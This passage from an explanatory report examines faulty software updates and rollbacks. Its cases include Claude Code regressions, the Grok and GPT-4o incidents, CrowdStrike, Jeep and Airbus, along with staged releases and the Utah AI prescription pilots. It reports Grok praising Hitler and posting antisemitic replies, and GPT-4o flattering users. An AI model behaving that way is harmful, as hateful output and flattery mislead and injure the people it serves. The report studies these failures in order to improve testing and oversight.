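A fault can also affect only some copies of a chatbot, because the copies run on different hardware. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip, and two of the three faults occurred only on Google's TPUs. Volvo's brake failure likewise occurred only in cars with both the new software and a particular module. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces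 of code automatically. A unit test might have caught the faulty shortcut, but the fault appeared so unpredictably that the test could also have missed it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

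On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users soon said that the program felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium. The company restored the old default on April 7, after 34 days, most of which it had spent deciding whether to act on the complaints.

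The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. Anthropic also temporarily stores recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, and clears it after a period of inactivity. If a user returned after more than an hour, the whole conversation had to be processed again. On March 26, Anthropic began deleting old reasoning from these conversations to reduce the work.

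After a long break in a conversation, the program should have deleted Claude's older reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had done things, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also kept changing the conversation, so the cache stopped helping, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

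This change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10, which was 15 days after the release.

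On April 16, Anthropic made the third change, adding an instruction to the system prompt because the new Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no regression. Anthropic then ran a broader set of tests while removing lines of the prompt to measure their effects. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

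A drop of that size is easy to miss. If two versions each get a share *a* of *n* test questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, the typical difference between their scores by chance alone is:

typical chance difference = √(2 × a × (1 − a) ÷ n)

If two versions of a model each have 80 percent accuracy on a 200-question test, their scores will typically differ by 4 percentage points by chance, so a real drop of 3 points would not stand out. The test would need about 1,400 questions for that drop to be twice the typical chance difference. Fewer would be enough if the two versions mostly got the same questions right.

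The changes also made one another harder to detect. The first two overlapped for 12 days, one affecting users who kept the default setting and the other affecting users who returned to old sessions. Some users would have found the tool shallow and others forgetful, while many noticed nothing. Fixing one fault would not have stopped the other group's complaints, so a correct repair could have looked useless. Anthropic shipped the third change six days after fixing the second, so it must have seemed like one long decline to many users.

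Outsiders had gathered good evidence by then. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published data from 6,852 Claude Code sessions, according to the blog Rentier Digital. Anthropic reversed the first change on April 7 but did not publish its full explanation until April 23. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had earlier answered complaints by pointing to its public list of changes.

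Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty caching code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not (InfoQ, 2026). Better models may well catch more such bugs before release. But this test covered a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the company did not report how often Opus 4.7 would flag sound code by mistake.

### Grok's old instructions

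At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed code used by its chatbot Grok on the social network X. The change accidentally restored old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it answered and not to worry about offending people. Grok began to praise Hitler and post antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours. Its staff found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions, much as Anthropic later did. In its statement, xAI did not explain what the change was for or how the company had tested it.

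Reversing the update did not remove what Grok had already posted. During the incident it had called itself "MechaHitler", and the name became a meme. Willison (2025) quotes a later xAI statement about a separate fault in Grok 4, which searched the web when asked for its surname and could find the meme. xAI changed the prompt to stop this.

Two months before the Hitler posts, Grok made false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in reply to questions on many subjects. Users on X noticed, and the chatbot seemed normal again the next day. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company said an employee had bypassed its code review.

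### Faults that took weeks or months to find

Users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, began complaining in September 2025 that it had got worse. OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the tool became less accurate when it repeatedly summarized a long conversation. A bug also made answers switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

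The team missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch traced it to a security change that OpenAI had shipped on October 1, a month before the team published its findings. The developer reported the cause on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the change shipped, and the fix is dated the next day. As the person who found the fault, the developer may overstate its importance, but the dates refer to public code records.

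On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened two of GPT-5.2's reasoning settings because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more reasoning, and restored it 25 days later, on February 4.

A habit learned in training can persist through several versions of a model. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent. Staff noticed the increase that month but did not find it alarming. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but two thirds of the uses of "goblin". The habit also spread to responses without that personality, and later training on the model's own writing probably reinforced it.

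OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins only after it launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress it. The goblin mentions did little harm, but a more dangerous habit could spread the same way, and it would be harder to detect if it didn't involve a particular word that could be counted.

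### Times to notice and reverse

The table leaves out the goblins, which OpenAI had no single update to reverse.

| Incident | Purpose of the change | Who noticed | Time to notice or find the cause | Release to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Better use of feedback and memory | Users and staff | 3 days | 5 days |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorized | Users | Within a day | About 1 day |
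| o4-mini, June 2025 | Better response length | Automatic monitor | Under a week | Under a week |
| Grok, July 2025 | Not published | Staff | Overnight | 16 hours |
| Sonnet 4 routing, August 2025 | Not published | Users | About 3 weeks before an investigation began | 30 days, plus up to 14 to reach all servers |
| Opus 4.1 servers, August 2025 | Probably efficiency | Not published | Not published | 56.5 hours |
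| Haiku 3.5 word choice, August 2025 | More accurate word choice | Not published | Not published | About 9 days |
| Codex security change, October 2025 | Security | A user | 99 days | 100 days |
| GPT-5.2 reasoning time, January 2026 | Faster answers | Not published | Not published | 25 days |
| Claude Code reasoning default, March 2026 | Faster answers | Users | Soon after release | 34 days |
| Claude Code caching, March 2026 | Cheaper, faster return to old sessions | Users | More than a week to find the cause | 15 days |
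| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | Shorter answers | Broader internal test | Up to 4 days | 4 days |

The median time from release to reversal is about a week. That is much faster than most vehicle recalls, mainly because AI companies control the servers. OpenAI needed about a day to restore GPT-4o for everyone, while dealers had yet to repair almost half of the vehicles in Ford's larger camera recall by the fourth quarterly report.

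Companies do not reliably notice faults in AI products faster than faults in vehicles. Volvo took 47 days to confirm its brake failure, and Waymo took 38 days from the first known school-bus violation to the decision to send a correction. Several of the AI faults lasted about as long before anyone understood them, and the Codex fault lasted far longer. Faults that visibly break a program are easier to find and fix. On January 31, 2026, Anthropic posted a fix for a memory leak in Claude Code 23 minutes after announcing that it had found the problem, according to its *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27* (2026).

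A fix can still take time to reach everyone. Anthropic had corrected its Sonnet 4 routing by September 4, 2025, but the fix did not reach all of its own servers until September 16 or Amazon's until September 18. Waymo took about as long to send its school-bus update to every car. Claude Code and Codex also run partly on users' own computers, so some fixes reach only people who install the new version.

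A brief fault can still do a lot of harm when the fleet is very large. The GPT-4o fault lasted about five days but could have affected many of the people who used ChatGPT that week, including some who were asking for deeply personal advice.

### What the companies promised

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to test for flattery, offer some updates in an optional early trial, and announce even subtle changes. The last promise is hard to check. OpenAI's notes list the January 2026 cut in reasoning time in an entry dated February 4, so they don't show whether OpenAI told users at the time.

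Anthropic promised in September 2025 to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on its live servers. Seven months later, its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems that Claude Code users were reporting. Anthropic may still have kept its promise, since the new faults were in Claude Code's own software and the company found its servers unaffected. It then promised to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to release more slowly any change that might make the model less intelligent. It also wanted more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex team had made the same change six months earlier, during its own investigation.

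xAI began publishing Grok's system prompt, which lets outsiders check one part of the product for themselves. The other promises mostly depend on the companies' own reports.

### The faults that companies don't publish

All of this evidence has a serious selection problem. Companies choose which faults to explain, usually after many people have complained, so a fault that made answers slightly worse for a few users might never appear in a public account.

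Outsiders may learn little about a fault, as with Google's Gemini. The small technology site Nokiapoweruser reported that Google had replaced a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash because it too often repeated the same text in a loop, but did not report how long the fault had lasted. In August 2026, users claimed that Google had secretly halved how much reasoning Gemini did for each request. Israel Hayom's *Is Google deliberately dumbing down Gemini* (2026) says nobody had independently confirmed this. The complaint may be wrong, as Willison says such complaints often are, but the Codex fault was real and OpenAI's own investigators had missed it.

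Companies also withdraw AI products for reasons other than a faulty update. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes a week in which companies pulled new features within days of releasing them. Including those cases in a count of faulty updates would mix bad product decisions with regressions.

No company publishes a full count of harmless updates, but OpenAI's notes allow a rough estimate of how often it reverses one kind of change. From August 2024 to October 2026, they list about 18 changes to the behavior of models already in use. OpenAI wholly or partly reversed three of these: the GPT-4o update, the o4-mini update and the accidental cut in GPT-5.2's reasoning. That is about one in six, but with so few updates the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 41 percent. The notes are also incomplete. For example, they omit the August 15,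 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model, which an OpenAI safety report uses as a baseline.

The rate is probably much lower for routine changes to the surrounding software. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI's engineers re-reviewed more than 100 changes to the system that passes requests to the model. The only unintended difference they found was two extra line breaks, which they concluded did not affect the answers. If those changes were typical, the rule used earlier for Waymo's tests would put the share of harmful ones below about 3 percent. A company that makes thousands of such changes a year could still ship dozens of harmful ones.

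## When going back to the previous version works

A rollback is often the quickest response to a faulty update, because the company doesn't have to write anything new and already knows how the old version behaves. It works only under four conditions:

- The company has kept the old version and can still run it.
- The company can reach every copy that has the faulty version.
- The old version still works with the data and software around it.
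- The old version is safer than the new one.

OpenAI met all four conditions in April 2025, when it restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. It had kept the old weights, it controlled the servers, and it had replaced the model only days before.

### Computers that couldn't receive the correction

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. The file contained settings for what suspicious behavior Falcon should look for, and no program code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in the program that checks such files let this one through. When Falcon loaded the file, Falcon tried to read memory outside the permitted area, which crashed Windows.

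CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, much faster than any of the AI companies reversed their faulty updates. This protected computers that had not yet received the file but did little for the others, because a computer that keeps crashing can't reliably download a correction. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

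Someone had to start each of these computers in safe mode, which loads only basic software, and delete the file. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reported that airlines were still recovering the next day. Microsoft released a recovery tool that ran from a USB stick, according to TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike*. Microsoft also advised customers to restart virtual machines in its cloud, and some needed as many as 15 restarts. Restarting presumably helped because a machine could sometimes download the correction before it crashed again.

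Customers could choose to keep Falcon one or two versions behind the latest release, but that choice covered only the program. The settings files went to everyone, so a customer who had stayed on an older version as a precaution could still receive the faulty file. CrowdStrike later promised customers more control over these files.

A device depends less on its connection if it stores the old version and reloads it when an update fails. The pacemakers that Abbott updated in 2017 could do this if an installation stopped partway. This ability wouldn't help with a fault that appears only after the new version has started normally.

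### Jeep's rollback over the air

Jeep's faulty update of October 2025 also disabled machines, but most of them could still receive a correction. On October 10, Jeep sent an OTA update to the telematics unit, which handles the car's wireless connection, in Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids. Afterwards the unit no longer communicated properly with the computer that controls the hybrid drive. That computer could reset while the car was moving, cutting power without warning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) lists 24,238 cars and says the manufacturer, FCA US, knew of no accidents or injuries.

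According to Bell's *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* (2025), Jeep began sending a second update on Saturday evening that restored the previous version. Owners had needed to accept the faulty update, but this one installed itself. It cured the fault, and going back was safe because the first update had not repaired anything critical, as Hurd's *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (2025) explains. Jeep could send the second update remotely because the bug had left the wireless connection working. A different bug in the same unit could have cut that connection, and every car would then have needed a visit to a dealer.

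Even so, the rollback did not reach everyone quickly. The car had to be switched on for at least ten minutes somewhere with good cellular coverage. Owners couldn't tell whether it had worked, because the dashboard screen showed the same version number before and after. A week later, many owners whose cars had been towed to dealers still didn't have them back, according to Hurd's *Jeep Wrangler 4xe Owners Still Waiting for Answers* (2025).

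FCA US opened a formal safety investigation on October 14, three days after the rollback began. By then, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. FCA US filed a recall on October 17. The filing describes the interim fix as a change to "backend policy", which may be the rollback or a related change on the company's servers. Either way, FCA US did not consider it a final remedy. Its *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), dated October 23, told dealers that they could not sell the affected cars and that the permanent repair was still under development.

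### Six thousand aircraft

The following month, airlines rolled back flight-control software on aircraft in the Airbus A320 family. On October 30, 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 had briefly lost altitude while the autopilot was on. Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. The weakness affected one type of flight-control computer running software version L104, but not earlier versions. The European aviation regulator, EASA (2026), describes it as "a susceptibility introduced by a software update". According to Airbus, in the worst case the surfaces that tilt the nose up or down could move without a command and put more load on the aircraft than its structure could bear.

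EASA's November 28 order to airlines covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). On most of the newer ones, mechanics could load the previous software version, L103+, in a few hours, but some older aircraft needed a different computer. AeroMorning reported that an affected aircraft could not carry passengers again until it had one of these fixes.

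That rule gave airlines a reason to make the repair quickly, because they lose money every hour an aircraft can't fly. Car recalls are slower because owners can keep driving and put off the repair. Finding the cause took the longest. The order came 29 days after the JetBlue flight, and the work on each aircraft took about three hours. Airlines don't have to keep L103+ forever, because EASA's replacement directive (2026) also accepts later versions without the weakness.

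### Choosing between two known faults

Jeep and Airbus could go back because the old software was safer. If the faulty update contained a safety repair, going back restores the fault the update was meant to fix. The company then has to decide whether to return to the old version or keep the new one until a third version is ready.

The harm model can be adapted to this choice. Let r be the harm rate of the regression and h that of the old fault. A rollback would reach the fleet after B days, and a corrected third version after F days. For N products, the expected harm from now until the third version arrives is:

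with a rollback: N × (r × B + h × (F − B))

without a rollback: N × r × F

harm prevented by the rollback: N × (r − h) × (F − B)

Rolling back prevents harm if the fault the update introduced is more dangerous than the one it fixed, and the old version can reach the fleet before a corrected third version does.

In the invented fleet of 100,000 vehicles, the old fault causes 0.1 injuries a day and the regression causes one. Suppose a rollback takes one day and a third version takes 60. Over those 60 days, rolling back leads to 6.9 injuries, compared with 60 from waiting for the third version. If the third version takes only five days, rolling back leads to 1.4 injuries and waiting leads to 5. But if the regression is half as dangerous as the old fault and the third version takes 60 days, rolling back leads to about 6 injuries and waiting leads to 3.

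In 2025, Boston Scientific told doctors to keep installing a pacemaker update that had two minor faults, because the old software was more dangerous. Volvo's brake failure was far worse than the blank camera, so a rollback would have made sense if the fix had been months away instead of five days.

These calculations assume that the old fault is as dangerous as it was before the update. A security hole may be more dangerous afterwards, because releasing a repair can show attackers where the hole is. A company that then goes back to the old version exposes its fleet to attackers who know what to look for.

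### An old version that no longer fits

In May 2024, the wireless speaker maker Sonos replaced the app that controls its speakers. The new app had many faults, and customers asked for the old one back. The chief executive, Patrick Spence, said in August that he had hoped to release it again "until very recently", according to TechRadar's *Sorry, Sonos fans*. But Sonos had since changed the software on its speakers and servers to suit the new app. Its tests showed that bringing back the old one would "make the problems worse, not better", as What Hi-Fi?'s *Sorry, Sonos fans* reported.

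Sonos still had the old app, but three months of other updates had made it unusable. Saved data can also make it hard to go back. If a new version converts people's files to a format that the old one can't read, the company has to convert them back or lose whatever people have saved since the update. Going back gets harder the longer a fault goes unnoticed.

With language models, the part that no longer fits may be the customer's prompt. Yu and colleagues kept the prompt fixed whenever they compared two models. But their separate results for the simple prompt and the list of questions show what would happen to a developer who changed prompts after an upgrade and then had to go back to the old model:

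| Stage | Model | Prompt | Agreement with human grades, 2019 searches | 2020 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | GPT-4o Mini | Simple | 55.8% | 60.3% |
| After the upgrade | GPT-5 Mini | Simple | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| After changing the prompt | GPT-5 Mini | List of questions | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| After a rollback of the model only | GPT-4o Mini | List of questions | 39.0% | 50.4% |

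Agreement falls at the upgrade, partly recovers when the developer changes the prompt, and falls again at the rollback. To get back to the original 55.8 percent, the developer would also have to restore the old prompt. A company that rolls back a model can't restore its customers' old prompts for them, and it may not know which customers have changed theirs.

### What going back gives up

A rollback also loses the correct answers that only the new version gave. In Yu and colleagues' tests with the simple prompt, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned correct grades into wrong ones in 6.7 percent of cases. Going back did so in 21.8 percent of cases, more than half of those Llama 3.1 had graded correctly.

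The 15.1-point difference between those two figures is the improvement in accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the upgrade lost 40 correct answers and gained 90, so going back would lose the 90 and regain the 40. Whenever an upgrade raises accuracy, going back loses more correct answers than the upgrade did. Yu and colleagues kept the prompt the same, so their figures are not evidence that users had adapted to the new model.

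By the same arithmetic, going back is better when an upgrade makes a model worse at a task. With the simple prompt, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini turned 28 percent of all grades from right to wrong. Going back would correct those and turn only about 7 percent from right to wrong.

Yu and colleagues are mainly concerned about developers who go back to save money, since companies often cut the price of old models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3.5 Turbo three times within a year as it released versions of GPT-4. Their concern is sound for an upgrade like Llama's, but a developer using GPT-5 Mini with the simple prompt would get better grades from the older model, so developers need to test both versions on their own task.

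### When users want the other version

People also adapt to a model in ways that no benchmark measures. After users complained about losing GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI could bring it back for paying users because it had kept the old model in working order.

This kind of attachment can make a safety rollback harder, because people may like the flaw that prompted it. Users in OpenAI's small trial liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. If people complain after a company removes a version like that, the number of complaints doesn't show whether they miss a useful ability or the flattery.

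Offering both versions lets users choose, but anyone who picks the old one still gets its faults. The company also has to keep testing and repairing two models. Keeping both may be reasonable when the disagreement is about tone, but it is much harder to justify when the version people prefer is dangerous.

### Copies that the company doesn't control

Which users a rollback affects depends on where the model runs and who chooses the version. Many businesses use a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. They can often specify a version and keep using it after a newer one comes out.

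| How people use the model | Who chooses the version | Can the developer withdraw a faulty version? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on the developer's servers | Mostly the developer | Yes, for everyone |
| API with a fixed version | The customer, from those still on offer | Yes, but customers' products may stop working |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever has the copy | No |

Staying on one version of a model protects a business from regressions in later ones. If the business tries a newer version and finds a problem, it can often go back by changing the model's name in its code. But when a developer fixes a dangerous behavior in its latest model, customers who stay on an earlier version don't get the fix.

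Staying on one version also doesn't prevent every change that affects the answers. Anthropic's server faults in August 2025 made Claude worse even though its weights stayed the same, so customers using a fixed version could still have received bad answers. CrowdStrike's customers had a similar problem when they delayed updates to the program but still received new settings files.

Downloaded weights give users the most dependable rollback, because nobody can take the old version away. In 2026, Sheng and Lu could still compare models from as far back as July 2023 by running them on their own hardware. This permanence is a serious problem for a developer that discovers a dangerous fault, because it can't change the copies people already have, even if it releases a better version and removes the old one from its website. Carmakers know how many vehicles they have recalled and can look up most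 of the owners, but a developer usually has no list of who is running its weights. Nobody could therefore calculate a completion rate, and the exposure time has no limit.

### Sending only some requests back

In a partial rollback, a company restores the old version for only some users, features or requests. Sheng and Lu tried this with individual requests, sending the riskiest 10 percent to the old model and the rest to the new one.

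They compared two ways of choosing that 10 percent. One was to pick the answers in which the new model had the least confidence, and the other the cases where the two models differed most in the probabilities they gave to the same text. Choosing at random would repair about 10 percent of the negative flips.

| Update and test | Flips repaired, using confidence | Flips repaired, using the difference between models | Change in overall accuracy, using the difference |
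|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Using the difference between models repaired more than a quarter of the flips in all three trials, but overall accuracy clearly rose in only one. The old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly, and in the other two trials these losses canceled or slightly exceeded the repairs. The one clear gain is weak evidence because HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 1.8 points is about three more correct programs. Sheng and Lu also picked the measure of difference for each trial after seeing the results, which a company handling live requests could not do.

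Selective fallback could still be worthwhile if the answers it corrects matter more than the ones it makes wrong. For example, a company might use the old model only for questions about drug doses, if that model was known to be more reliable on them.

The amount of computing needed depends on how the company picks which requests go to the old model. If it uses the new model's confidence, which comes from that model's own output, the old model has to run on only a tenth of the traffic, but measuring the difference between the models requires running both on every request. In the Gemma trial, the measure that worked required the old model to write a full answer each time, even though users would see only a tenth of those answers. A business that reaches a model through an API may not be able to use this method, because the method needs detailed probabilities from inside both versions.

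## Releasing updates in stages and watching for faults

Going back to an old version is much easier when only a few people have the new one. A staged release keeps that number small until the company has evidence that the update works. Software engineers call the method "canarying", after the canaries that miners carried to warn them of poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes it as a comparison between a small group that gets the update and a control group that keeps the old version. A typical release goes like this:

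1. First group: engineers send the update to a small share of users or machines, such as 5 percent, that resembles the rest.
2. Waiting period: they leave it there long enough to meet normal conditions, including the busiest hours, because some faults appear only under heavy load.
3. Measures: they watch for problems that users would notice, such as failed requests or slow answers.
4. Stopping rule: if the first group does worse than the control group by more than a set amount, they pause the release and restore the old version.
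5. Widening: if it doesn't, they send the update to a larger group, where they can look for subtler faults, and eventually to everyone.

In Google's example, an update makes 20 percent of the requests it handles fail. If only 5 percent of all requests go to the new version, the overall failure rate is 1 percent. Engineers who watched only the overall rate might mistake that for ordinary noise, so they need to count each version's failures separately.

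The rule for stopping a release is hard to set, because loosening it to avoid false alarms lets more bad updates through. If engineers watch 12 unrelated measures, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmless update has a 46 percent chance of setting off at least one. Google recommends watching about a dozen measures at most, and warns that people start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms.

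The navigation company Waze estimates that staged releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. The article promotes a release tool that Google helped to build, so the estimate may be too high. Even if it is right, staged releases would not prevent the other three quarters, though some of those incidents probably had nothing to do with an update.

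### How much a clean trial proves

How much a first group without any faults proves depends on its size. The limit of 3/n used earlier for Waymo's tests, often called the rule of three, comes from the chance that n independent cases are all clean, (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the fault rate. Setting that chance to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so:

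upper limit on the fault rate ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication in a procedure. The rule works well when n is above 30.

One example of the rule is a Utah pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes topical acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them each day. In the last stage, physicians check only a weekly sample.

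If a fault never appears in the first 100 patients, its true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that full review ends with the 500th patient, which would lower that upper limit to 0.6 percent. ASCO AI in Oncology describes 500 patients in the second stage alone, which would bring the total to 600 and the limit to 0.5 percent.

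These limits apply only when a kind of fault never occurs in the trial. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations, so reviewers may disagree with a few of the first 100. The rule suits rarer and more serious mistakes, such as prescribing a drug to someone who should not have it.

| Cases without a fault | Upper limit on the fault rate | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1 case in 10,000 |
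|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 88% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Missing a rare fault may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would be mild and easy to undo, but it would be much less acceptable for heart drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more evidence as the risk rises, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

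Utah's requirements for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, show why multiple stages help. Physicians must agree with more than 98 percent of the first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If physicians would disagree with 3 percent of a system's decisions, it has about a 13 percent chance of passing the first stage by luck, but almost no chance of passing the second.

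The cases also have to be ones where the fault could appear. In another Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. At first, Doctronic could move to the next stage after 250 renewals in total, an average of little more than one per drug. Utah later changed the rule to require 250 renewals for each group of medications. The change was sensible, because 250 good renewals of antidepressants are very little evidence that the AI handles diabetes drugs well.

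Cases without faults count fully only as evidence about the version that handled them. If Nolla retrained its model after the 400th patient, the earlier results would be weak evidence about any behavior the retraining could have changed.

Once full review ends, faults take longer to find. Utah's office sets a minimum sample of 10 percent for the last stage in its general description of these pilots. If reviewers check one prescription in ten, about ten faulty ones will go out, on average, by the time they see the first faulty one. If a fault affects one prescription in 1,000, reviewers will first see it after about 10,000 prescriptions, on average. Patients may report a problem sooner, and the office requires physicians to review every reported adverse event.

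### Faults that the first group can't show

The rule of three assumes that every case has the same chance of exposing the fault, but many faults need a particular trigger. For example, Nolla's system must not prescribe to anyone who is pregnant. If one applicant in 50 is pregnant, 500 applicants will test that safeguard only about ten times. If it correctly refuses all ten, the exact formula gives an upper limit of about 26 percent on its failure rate. Utah's office describes these safeguards as fixed rules, so engineers can also check them with invented patients. It is harder to invent realistic photographs to test how the AI judges acne severity.

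Some triggers never occur in the first group. A trial of driverless-car software in July would encounter few stopped school buses, however many miles the cars drove. The best remedy is to choose the first group for variety as well as size. For Volvo's brake software, that would have meant including cars with the newer control module and driving them down long hills. But nobody can list every trigger in advance, so some will still be missing.

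Ordinary users may also never try what an attacker would. According to the Utah office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months of the Doctronic pilot, but outside testers had found possible weaknesses by trying to misuse the system. At that point, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every renewal.

A larger trial doesn't help if nobody measures the fault. Adding users to OpenAI's April 2025 trial of GPT-4o, for example, would only have measured more precisely how much people liked being flattered. Agreement with physicians, a measure used in the Utah pilots, can also miss faults, because the AI and the physician can make the same mistake. A physician who reads a prescription on the day it goes out also can't know how the patient's skin will react a month later. Catching that kind of harm requires a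 waiting period longer than the harm takes to appear.

### When waiting does more harm than good

While the first group tries a repair, the other vehicles still have the old fault. Suppose the company in the invented example sends its repair to 5,000 of its 100,000 vehicles and waits ten days. In that time, the old fault in the other 95,000 vehicles will cause about 0.95 injuries on average.

If the repair has introduced the regression, the first group will have 0.5 injuries from it on average in ten days, which gives a 39 percent chance of at least one. If engineers recognize that the regression caused the injury and stop the release, they avoid nearly all of the 30 injuries it would have caused across the fleet. Since the chance of a regression is 13 percent, the wait prevents about 1.5 injuries (0.13 × 0.39 × 30), which makes it only just worthwhile. If the old fault were twice as dangerous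 and the regression were no worse, waiting would lead to 1.9 injuries from the old fault, and it would be better to send the repair to everyone at once.

In general, waiting is worthwhile if:

h × (1 − a) × D < p × c × r × T₂

The left side is the harm from delay, and the right side is roughly the harm the trial prevents. Here a is the share of the fleet in the first group, D is the number of days the rest of the fleet waits, and c is the chance that the trial exposes a regression. The other symbols have the same meanings as in the harm model.

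The company can improve c by watching for events more common than injuries, such as near misses, which helps more here than a longer trial would. If the regression causes ten near misses for every injury, a first group of 5,000 has a 95 percent chance of at least one near miss within six days. Waiting six days then allows 0.57 injuries and prevents about 3.7.

A reasonable rule for urgent repairs is to test them on a small group for at least an hour of use, then wait longer only while each extra day is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. An hour's delay across the invented fleet would cause about 0.004 injuries. An hour of testing would be enough to catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed computers as soon as they loaded the file.

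The company can also reduce the harm from waiting by limiting use, as with Waymo's restrictions on freeway driving, while engineers test a repair. An urgent update should contain only the repair.

### Monitoring after release

The first group to receive an update can't expose every fault, so companies have to keep watching after everyone has it. One method is to run the same tests on every new version and compare the scores. Engineers can add a test after each new fault, but they need to keep the old tests so the scores stay comparable. Google points out that artificial requests can run most of a program's code but recreate few of the conditions that build up in real use. The Claude Code caching bug, for example, appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

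Engineers can test a new version under more realistic conditions by sending it a copy of each live request and discarding its answer. This is harder when requests have side effects. If a request requires an AI agent to pay a bill or send an email, the new version has to stop before doing it, so the test leaves out the step most likely to cause harm.

Comparing results before and after an update can be misleading. For example, if a company releases an update on Monday, it may be comparing a weekend with a working day, and people use the product differently on each. NHTSA had a similar problem when it tried to judge Tesla's Autopilot remedy. A group of similar cars that kept the old software over the same months would have made the comparison much easier.

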